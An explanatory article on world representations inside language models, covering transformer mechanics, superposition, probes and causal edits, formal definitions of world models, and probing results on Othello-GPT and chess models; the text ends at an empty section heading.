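# World representations inside language models, how attribution graphs find them, and how reliable they are

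## Background on language models and the dispute over world models

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing. The network predicts what comes next, an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true continuation a little more probable, and this is repeated billions of times. The network is not explicitly trained to represent cities, board games or dates, but researchers have found patterns in its internal activity that correspond to where a city lies or which piece stands on a square. They disagree about whether these patterns are representations of the world that the model uses to produce its output or by-products of word statistics.

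Most work on the question belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this field as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Token boundaries do not always fall where a reader would expect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". Because that model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, the model had to predict "dag" in lower case, as a single token.

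The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token and large ones use up to tens of thousands. This vector starts what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. There is one stream for each position in the text, and every layer adds its result to it. If a₁ is the output of the first attention layer and m₁ that of the first MLP layer (both explained below), the stream at a given position is a running sum:

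h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where h₀ is the starting vector. The stream does no processing of its own. It carries what earlier layers have written to the layers that come later, and a contribution stays in the sum unless some later layer writes its negative.

Attention layers move information between positions. In the acronym example the model makes its prediction at the final "N", but the letters it needs come from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", several tokens back. Each attention layer contains a number of heads that work in parallel. For the current position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key sets a weight:

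Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of these vectors and the softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and writes a transformed version of the total into the stream at position i. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the values settle what the head carries across.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the Ws and bs are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, and an MLP layer can then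 combine them into a signal for the Golden Gate Bridge.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the steps from embedding to logits to the softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

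Very small transformers illustrate what "word statistics" means. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it reproduces the frequencies of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one attention layer and no MLPs amounts to these word-pair frequencies plus a set of rules of the form "A appeared earlier, B is here now, so C becomes more likely". Such a model can be explained without positing a world representation, so the dispute is about what dozens of further layers add.

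### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to find out would be to check what each neuron responds to. This worked to some extent on older networks. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers found neurons in recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although no one had trained the networks to do so.

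The method mostly fails in transformers because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2020 count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A feature, for now, is anything in the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can happen in a network small enough to understand completely. The network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each feature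 was rarely active, it stored more than two, up to all five, by giving them overlapping directions.

The five directions overlap, so features can interfere with one another. The directions can be drawn as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active, the result measures 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the two opposite ones. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying ReLU sets the incorrect values to zero, so the network recovers the right feature at reduced strength. But when two features on either side of a third are active, their arrows add up to one that points exactly along the third. The same steps then detect the third feature, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. This interference matters little if two features seldom occur together, which is why superposition is useful when features are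 sparse.

The dimensions of large models give us reason to expect this kind of packing. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions. But superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, so finding them does not prove that superposition caused them.

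### Features, probes and interventions

Interpretability researchers mostly work with features instead of single neurons. In this technical sense, a feature is a direction or sparse unit in a model's activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The Golden Gate Bridge signal is an example. A feature may involve thousands of neurons, each contributing a little, and researchers measure its strength by projecting the model's activity onto the feature's direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues consider straight directions a useful approximation, but they list representations that instead follow curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

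A researcher can test whether a model's activations carry certain information by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations. To probe for parts of speech, for example, the researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations for each word at some layer, labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on words outside its training set, the information can be read from the activations at that layer, but this does not show whether the model uses it.

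Showing that a representation has a causal role requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run to see what depends on them. Barez and colleagues cite work on refusal, the behaviour in which a chatbot declines a request. Researchers found a direction in the residual stream that could steer a model towards or away from refusing. The change in behaviour is evidence that this direction has a causal role. Reading the activations alone could not have provided that evidence. Refusal may also depend on other structures that nobody has yet located.

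### Parrots and predictors

The dispute over world models began as an argument about what text can teach, before most of these tools were in wide use. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, as a language model is, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form here is the text itself, and meaning is what the text connects to in the minds and circumstances of the people who use it.

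Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities. In their view, such a system has no intention to communicate anything, and it draws neither on a world model nor on any idea of what its reader is thinking. They argued that fluent output looks coherent because human readers cannot help imagining a speaker with intentions behind whatever they read. They also cited tests of models such as BERT, which had posted record scores on benchmarks of language understanding. Other researchers had shown that some of this success came from spurious cues in the questions and disappeared when the cues were removed.

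The argument is stronger on intent than on world models. Its premise, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, is a fair reason to doubt that a model means anything by its sentences. But a network with no intentions could still contain a pattern that tracks the position of pieces on a board, since move lists carry information about boards whether or not anyone means anything by them. The benchmark evidence shows only that particular models failed particular tests.

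The opposing view is that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued this in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in 2023 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever do more than match humans. Sutskever granted that the process is statistical, but said that the statistics have causes in the world and that a system that has to compress them will do best by capturing those causes.

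The argument depends on what "well enough" means. It explains why a world representation would help with prediction, but it does not show that training will find one, since data is finite and a network may predict nearly as well with something simpler. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, stress that the usual training objective is local. It scores one next token at a time, and a model can often lower its error by exploiting correlations between nearby tokens without learning the structure behind them.

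Argument alone could not settle the dispute, so researchers turned to experiments. An influential early case was Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers searched it for an internal representation of the board. More results have followed, but researchers still disagree. Zhong and colleagues still call the existence of coherent world models in language models "a core debate".

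### The same answers from different mechanisms

Questioning a model, however extensively, may not settle whether it has a world model. Suppose two models answer questions about which of two cities lies further north, for a list of 100 cities. One stores 100 latitudes, one for each city, and compares them. The other stores a separate answer for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. Only the first has anything like a map, but both give the same answer to every question about the list.

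A tester can ask a harder question, such as whether an invented town just north of Leeds lies north of London. The table of pairs has no entry for that town, but a third model, also without latitudes, could answer correctly by reusing a known city's answers for any new town the text places near it. Each new question rules out some mechanisms but leaves others that would have given the same answer. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a model may hold the latitudes but not apply them when the wording is unusual. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

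The difference is easier to see inside the models. If a researcher finds the number for Leeds in the model with latitudes and lowers it below London's, that one change should alter the model's answer for every city between the two. The table of pairs has no such number, so the researcher would have to edit each answer separately.

Studying a language model's internals can also give researchers a wrong picture of the model. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to chart the steps from prompt to output. They build these graphs on a substitute for the original model, and they warn that the substitute may use different mechanisms. Similarly, a probe might recover correct latitudes from activations that the model never uses, and the researcher would then conclude that the model has a map when it has only a table of pairs.

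An accurate account of how a model works does not show whether the model represents the world accurately. Researchers might establish that a model stores and compares latitudes, yet find that it wrongly places Edinburgh south of Leeds. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models predicted the next step of a journey almost perfectly, but they often failed to encode the street network as a whole, and small disturbances led them to produce invalid routes.

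The accuracy of a researcher's picture of a model is separate from the accuracy of the model's picture of the world. In the example of the misplaced Edinburgh, the researcher is right about where the model places the city, but the model places it wrongly. The researcher needs an intervention on the model to confirm where it places Edinburgh, and an atlas to confirm that the location is wrong.

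## Stating what would count as a world representation

Before testing whether a language model represents the latitude of Edinburgh, a researcher has to say what that claim means. Provisionally, a world representation is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some state of affairs outside the text and that the model uses to produce its output. Both "corresponds" and "uses" need stricter definitions, because almost any network would qualify if they were read loosely.

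A toy world makes it easier to see what each requirement adds. A counter starts at position 0 on a ring of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The move "right" adds one and "left" subtracts one, wrapping around between 4 and 0. A bell rings whenever a move ends at 0. A network receives the list of moves so far and predicts the next word, "bell" or "quiet". Its training data contains no mention of a ring or a position.

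### A definition that experimenters can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α that turns the world into input data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Cutting it at some layer gives f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ computes the activations Z from the input and f₂ computes the output from the activations:

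W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

The activations contain a world model if there is a space M, with a function φ₁ from W to M and a function g from Z to M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In the toy world, W is the counter with its bell, α produces the list of moves, and M is a plane in which the five positions are equally spaced points on a circle. The function φ₁ gives the counter's actual position. The right-hand side computes a point in M by writing down the moves, running the network up to the chosen layer, and applying the probe g to the activations. If both sides always give the same point, the network contains a model of the position.

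The researcher must choose both φ₁ and g from classes of "simple" functions fixed in advance. Otherwise, one could pick any g, define φ₁ to match its output, and call the result a world model. A very complicated g might also do the interesting computation itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. Researchers usually choose linear functions for g. Choosing a class for φ₁ is harder because nobody can write down the world of film reviews or city streets as a mathematical object. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand and a human labeller can apply, a criterion they concede is vague.

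Several trivial cases still pass, so the definition includes further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function h can read it directly from the input, meaning that no permitted h satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. The ring meets this condition when the permitted functions are linear. A linear function of the moves can add the rights and subtract the lefts, but it cannot wrap around from 4 to 0, so the network has to compute the wraparound. If the counter moved along a straight track, the sum would already be the position, so a world model of the track would not count as learned.

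This condition is stricter than it looks because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, including which capital belongs to which country. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could recover places and dates from the activations of language models, but Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to show that the models learned this structure. One check, which they take from earlier work on probes, is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does just as well.

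A world model is *emergent*, in their sense, if no simple function can recover it from the output, meaning that no permitted h satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. If the network's task were to name the counter's position, finding the position in its last layers would be unsurprising. But the bell network's output does not determine the position, because "quiet" fits four of the five positions.

So far nothing requires the network to use what the probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *causally complete* if it settles the output by itself, which means that some function φ₂ from M to Y satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The bell network could meet this standard, but no one expects to find such a model in ChatGPT. For larger systems they use a weaker condition. The researcher picks a simplified aspect A of the output, with a function h from Y to A, and requires

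h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

where the chosen aspect has to vary from input to input. They call a model that meets this condition *causal*. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, though an incomplete one, since mood does not determine the next letter.

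Finally, a *local* world model satisfies the equations only for a subset W′ of the world's states. For example, a language model might track the counter while reading about the ring but not while reading a recipe. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems.

The definition is deliberately about internals. Li and colleagues would deny that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position from a table of move sequences. They also leave out the effects of actions, so a network can meet all their conditions at each moment without representing how one state leads to the next.

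### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers of mind worked on a similar problem long before language models existed. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what makes an internal state be about one thing and not another. He calls this the content question and says it has no agreed answer. One family of answers relies on structural correspondence, a mapping between internal states and outside things that preserves the relations among them. In a well-known example, cells in a rat's hippocampus are each most active in a certain place, and cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. The relations can differ in kind, so connection strength in the brain can stand in for distance on the ground.

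Correspondence alone is far too easy to find when nothing constrains the structure on the internal side, as Shea (2014) points out in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*. For example, any five distinct states of any network can be paired with the five positions on the ring in 120 ways. Under each pairing, a researcher can create a perfect correspondence with the ring by defining two states as "adjacent" whenever their positions are.

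The remedy is to require exploitation, which means that the system relies on the correspondence and its success depends on it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits this requirement into two questions. One is causal sensitivity, or whether later processing responds to the internal relations at all. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some relation among things in the environment. The shades represent nothing, in part because nothing in the brain responds to them.

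Success relevance requires that the system does well at its task because its internal structure matches this particular outside structure. Williams imagines a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain processes the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids does not explain how the frog catches flies.

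Exploitation in this full sense requires a correspondence to exploit, but causal influence does not. Over a long run of random moves the bell rings about one time in five, so the network could improve its predictions with a constant that makes "quiet" four times as probable as "bell". Removing the constant would make the predictions worse, but it cannot represent the counter's position because it stays the same wherever the counter is. A successful edit shows only that something matters to the output. To establish what it represents, the researcher also has to show that it varies with the thing it is supposed to represent.

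Williams describes experiments by Merullo and colleagues (2024) that bear on causal sensitivity in language models. They took a vector from a model as it was answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland. When they added the same vector to a state that would have produced "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". This suggests that the offset between a country and its capital affects the model's computation, which is a stronger result than showing that single activations matter. However, the edit did nothing in 37% of cases.

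Text-only models present a further complication because text has a structure of its own. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so a network that has learned only how "turquoise" and "navy" are used will also correspond, indirectly, to the colours. Williams proposes an experiment to separate the structure of the text from that of the world. The researcher adjusts a layer's geometry to match the real-world structure more closely, then adjusts it to match the statistics of the text, and compares the effects on performance. This works only if the two structures differ somewhere. Country and capital names are a promising case, since writers plausibly mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

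Williams argues that the standard for good performance depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model fine-tuned on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness would fail. In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for city names towards or away from the correct coordinates. Shifts away made the models markedly worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth although the models had only learned to predict text, and that they never tried the rival edit based on word statistics. The second objection seems more serious, because true and probable answers will usually agree about which country Tokyo is in, whereas an edit to the coordinates may also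 have disturbed word associations that lie along the same direction.

### From decoding to simulation

The various requirements add up to a series of claims about the bell network, each stronger than the one before.

1. A probe can decode the position from the activations, including for lists of moves that were not in the probe's training set.
2. The network uses the position. If a researcher changes the code for position 2 into the code for position 0, the prediction changes from "quiet" to "bell".
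3. The network represents the transitions between positions. If the researcher writes in position 2 and the next move is "right", the code for position 3 appears.
4. The transitions form one coherent whole. Every route to a position leaves the network with the same expectations about what follows.
5. The network can run the whole forward. It can apply the transitions to moves that nobody has made, while keeping a separate record of where the counter is.

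The second claim can be true without the third. Suppose the network recounts all the right and left moves after each new move and wraps the total around the ring. Editing the position will change the current prediction, so the network uses the position. But after the next move, it will recount from the original list, and the edit won't affect the new position. The network represents the position after every move, but it doesn't represent stepping from one position to the next.

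A network can get most transitions right without having a coherent representation. For example, it might have two codes for position 2, one for arrivals from 1 and one for arrivals from 3. "Right" correctly leads to 3 from the first code, but leads to 4 from the second. Nearly every step is correct, but the effect of "right" at position 2 depends on how the counter got there, so no ring of five positions fits the network's behaviour. A coherent representation can still be wrong. A network that always treated "left" as two steps would fit a consistent ring that differs from the actual one.

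The words "implicit" and "emergent" describe how a representation is built and where it came from, so they do not belong to this order. An implicit representation is spread across learned weights and activations, with no separate component that engineers built to hold or update it. An emergent representation arises from training on prediction, although no one designed it or directly rewarded it. (Some researchers use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A representation can be both implicit and emergent and still support only the weakest claim, that a probe can decode it.

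An explicit simulator is a system with a dedicated state and a transition rule that it can run forward to compare possible futures. It supports the fifth claim by construction, though its rule may be inaccurate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual parts: an encoder that compresses an observation into a compact state, a recurrent component that carries information from earlier steps, a dynamics model that predicts the next state, and a decoder that can turn states back into observations. To plan, the system encodes what it observes once, proposes an action, predicts the resulting state, and continues from that state without new observations from the real environment. The definitions do not rule out an ordinary language model doing something equivalent without dedicated parts, but whether one could is an open empirical question.

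Authors apply the term "world model" to very different points in this order. Oh notes that it traditionally meant an explicit model of an environment's dynamics and that many researchers now extend it to any internal representation that captures predictive regularities. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used it for a network they built and trained to predict an environment. Such a network is the f in the diagram under Li and colleagues' definition, and it may or may not contain a world model M. Vafa and colleagues, who trained the Manhattan taxi models, looked for coherence in the models' outputs without examining their internals. Two researchers using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same network has a world model, and both can be right.

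In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) would drop the yes-or-no question. They reanalysed one of the taxi models and found that its capacities can succeed or fail separately. They prefer to study a network's "world modeling", meaning the processes that represent an environment and use that representation. This wording is more useful in practice because anyone who makes a claim has to say which capacity they tested.

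### Three systems on the ring

To compare the strongest claims, we need a task that involves choosing, so the goal is now to ring the bell in as few further moves as possible. Three systems each read a list of up to ten moves and choose the next one.

The memoriser has a table that gives the best next move for each of the 2,046 possible lists. The tracker stores only the current position. It has ten transitions (five positions, two moves each) and a fixed reply for each position away from the bell: "left" at 1 and 2, "right" at 3 and 4. The planner also stores the position and the transitions, but has no fixed replies. It copies the position, applies "right" until the copy reaches 0, counts the steps, does the same with "left", and chooses the shorter route. From position 3 it finds two steps to the right and three to the left, so it chooses "right".

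All three choose the same moves. This memoriser would fail on a list of eleven moves, but a memoriser with a larger table would not. An edit distinguishes the memoriser from the tracker more clearly. The lists "right, right" and "left, left, left" both end at 2, and they produce the same internal state in the tracker. If a researcher uses one list to find an edit that changes 2 into 3, the same edit will work on the other list, and the reply will change from "left" to "right" in both cases. In the memoriser, as in the table of city pairs, the researcher would have to edit each reply separately.

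A linear probe could mislead the researcher. If the memoriser has one unit per list, the probe can assign each unit the position where that list ends, and it will be right every time on the lists it was trained on. The knowledge of positions is then in the probe rather than the memoriser. Testing the probe on lists left out of its training set reveals this, because it has learned nothing about their units and does no better than chance.

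The edit does not separate the tracker from the planner, since both store the position and respond to a change in it. One way to tell them apart is to announce that the passage between 4 and 0 is closed. A planner that can delete this transition from its rule will switch to "left" at 3 immediately, because that is now the only way. The tracker will keep replying "right" at 3 until someone retrains it. Again, a tracker with a second set of replies for a closed passage would also pass this test.

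The planner's intermediate states before it chooses would give more direct evidence. With the counter at 3, the planner's copy moves through 4 and 0, then through 2, 1 and 0, while its record of the actual position stays at 3. If a researcher found these states and changed the copy from 4 to 2 after the first step to the right, that route would appear to take four steps instead of two, and the planner should choose "left". This edit distinguishes the planner from the tracker and the memoriser, which have no such intermediate states. The earlier edit also distinguishes the planner from the memoriser, because it carries over between lists only in the planner.

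### When prediction should produce a representation

Many different networks could predict the bell perfectly, which raises the question of why training would favour one that represents the position. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for an idealised case.

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, an invertible function ψ turns d hidden variables z, each either −1 or 1, into the observed data, x = ψ(z). A network learns the world model if its internal representation Φ(x) recovers z up to some simple transformation. Accurate prediction cannot guarantee this, because many scrambled versions of z contain the same information and allow equally accurate predictions. Something else has to favour the right version, and they assume that it is a preference for simple functions.

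Simplicity here means low degree. Any function of variables that take the values −1 and 1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. For example, 3z₁ − z₂ has degree 1, and z₁z₂z₃ has degree 3. For a function with several outputs, the degrees of the outputs are added together, and for a computation in stages, the degrees of the stages are added together. The network can solve a task directly from x, or it can first compute Φ(x) and solve the task from there.

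For a single task, solving it directly never takes a higher total degree than computing the hidden variables first. With many tasks, the shared representation can have the lower total, because the network computes Φ once and reuses it. Suppose there are three hidden variables, each of degree 3 in the data, so that Φ has total degree 9. Suppose also that each task has degree 3 if solved directly but degree 1 given the hidden variables. For four tasks, the direct solutions have a total degree of 12, and the shared representation has 9 + 4 = 13. For five tasks, the totals are 15 and 14, so the shared representation has the lower total. More generally, by the theorem, a shared representation has the lower total degree if the total saving across tasks exceeds d².

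If every conceivable task is equally likely, all representations that preserve the information make tasks equally hard on average, since each makes some tasks easier and others harder. This changes when simple tasks are more common. To model that case, Zhang and colleagues draw a degree k at random, with a positive probability for every value from 1 to d, and then draw a task whose degree in the hidden variables is at most k. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables, except that their order and signs may differ.

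They also prove that recovering the variables can improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. For certain tasks that are much simpler in terms of the hidden variables, the solution built on the recovered variables makes no errors on the full range of inputs. A direct solution that is perfect on a restricted training set has a mean squared error above 1 on that full range, which is worse than always answering 0.

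These results concern the simplest solution, which ordinary training may not find. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that many networks do lean towards low-degree functions, but they also prove that the recovery can fail if a network's architecture makes the wrong functions simple to represent. The proof needs every combination of hidden variables to occur in training. It also needs some tasks of degree 1, where a hidden variable can itself be the answer, which is in tension with the idea that the network is never trained to output its world model. The probability of such tasks can be tiny, and they conjecture that in many settings the proof could do without them.

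The assumption that ψ is invertible seems the hardest to carry over to language. It requires the hidden variables and the data to determine each other completely. Even the ring violates this, because "right, right" and "left, left, left" are different data with the same position. To satisfy the theorem, z would have to include the entire history of moves, but the point of tracking a position is to discard that history. Text also fails to determine the hidden variables, since a sentence about a street leaves most of the street undescribed.

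The reasoning about sharing a representation across tasks does not depend on these details, and next-word prediction resembles the case with many tasks because a single training run includes a huge number of different prediction problems. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for a representation where many predictions depend on the same hidden state, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. When only a few predictions depend on a fact, a network may do just as well by learning each answer separately.

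## Finding a candidate representation with probes and edits

Board games are a good place to look for representations because a researcher can compute the exact state of the board after every move. The procedure is much the same for a chess position, a city's latitude or the plausibility of an event. It starts as in the earlier example of parts of speech: the researcher chooses a quantity, labels it for many inputs, records the activations, trains a probe and tests it on inputs it wasn't trained on. Most of the difficulty lies in the next two steps. A high score on this test is easy to get and often misleading, so the researcher compares it with the scores of suitable controls. The researcher then edits the activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

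### Two ways to find a direction

For a quantity with a few possible values, such as the contents of a square, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation vector and W has one row of learned weights for each value. The dot product of a row with x is the score for that value, and training adjusts W until the correct values get high probabilities. Each row is a direction in the model's activity.

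For a continuous quantity such as latitude, the researcher stacks the activations into a matrix A, with one row per input, puts the true values in Y, and solves a ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in its training set. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

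A difference-in-means direction requires no fitting. The researcher averages the activations for inputs that have some property, averages them for inputs that lack it, and subtracts:

v = (1/n₊) Σ x₊ − (1/n₋) Σ x₋

In a new pair of inputs, the one with the larger dot product v · x counts as having the property. This method cannot search through thousands of weights for a combination that happens to work. But v will include any other difference between the two groups, so researchers prefer pairs of inputs that differ only in the property.

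Either kind of direction can serve for an edit, x′ = x + αv, where α sets the size of the change.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A player who places a disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs. The list of moves does not directly give these colours, because a disc can change colour many times.

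In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still just 0.02%.

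Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small MLP that takes the activations as input, was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25% of squares when trained on an untrained copy of the network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

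Their edits tested whether the network uses this representation. They picked one disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent, with the probe's weights fixed, until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored some of the old board from unedited activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and extra moves as errors. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors, and the edit reduced this to 0.12.

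On a second set of 1,000 altered boards, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more convincing than the first because no legal game can reach these boards, so the network cannot have memorised how games continue from them.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, so it has to track which discs belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, compared with 75.0% with the black and white labels.

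A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only form weighted sums, so it could not compute the colour even if it could read m and t perfectly. It could still find the empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data in Li and colleagues' experiment. A probe that found these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white. The nonlinear probe could multiply m by t, so part of the apparent complexity came from the probe's task rather than the network's representation.

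The linear directions also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the stream, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The finding does not seem to depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with a reported accuracy of up to 99%.

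### What an untrained network already contains

A probe's score should usually be compared with its score on an untrained network rather than with chance. A network with random weights still receives the moves, and mixing their vectors randomly doesn't necessarily destroy the information in them. Since every Othello token names a square, a probe may be able to recover from the activations which squares have discs on them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, linear probes on the untrained network were right on as many as 73% of squares. Training the network raised this only to about 80%, while it raised the nonlinear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 98%.

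The control is to train the same probe on the same data with a randomly initialised copy of the network. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of only 34% to 37% for their untrained network. That baseline looks too low to be fair, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues' 73% is a safer comparison, and it is still far below 99.6%.

Karvonen (2024) used the same control for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Karvonen trained a 16-layer network to predict the next character in text records of 16 million human games. Linear probes then classified each square as blank or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece. They were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. The untrained network's score is presumably high because many squares are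 blank or still hold their original piece.

Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which the game text does not mention. A probe predicted the white player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method could have a fairly low average error. Karvonen therefore had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the untrained network.

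If a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, then training made the information easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show how much computation the network did to produce it. Nanda and colleagues' probe was already right on 90.9% of squares after the first layer of Othello-GPT. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version. A record of which squares each player has played may be enough to recover much of the board. The squares that depend on long chains of captures are a better test, but an average over all 64 squares gives them little weight.

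### When the probe supplies the map

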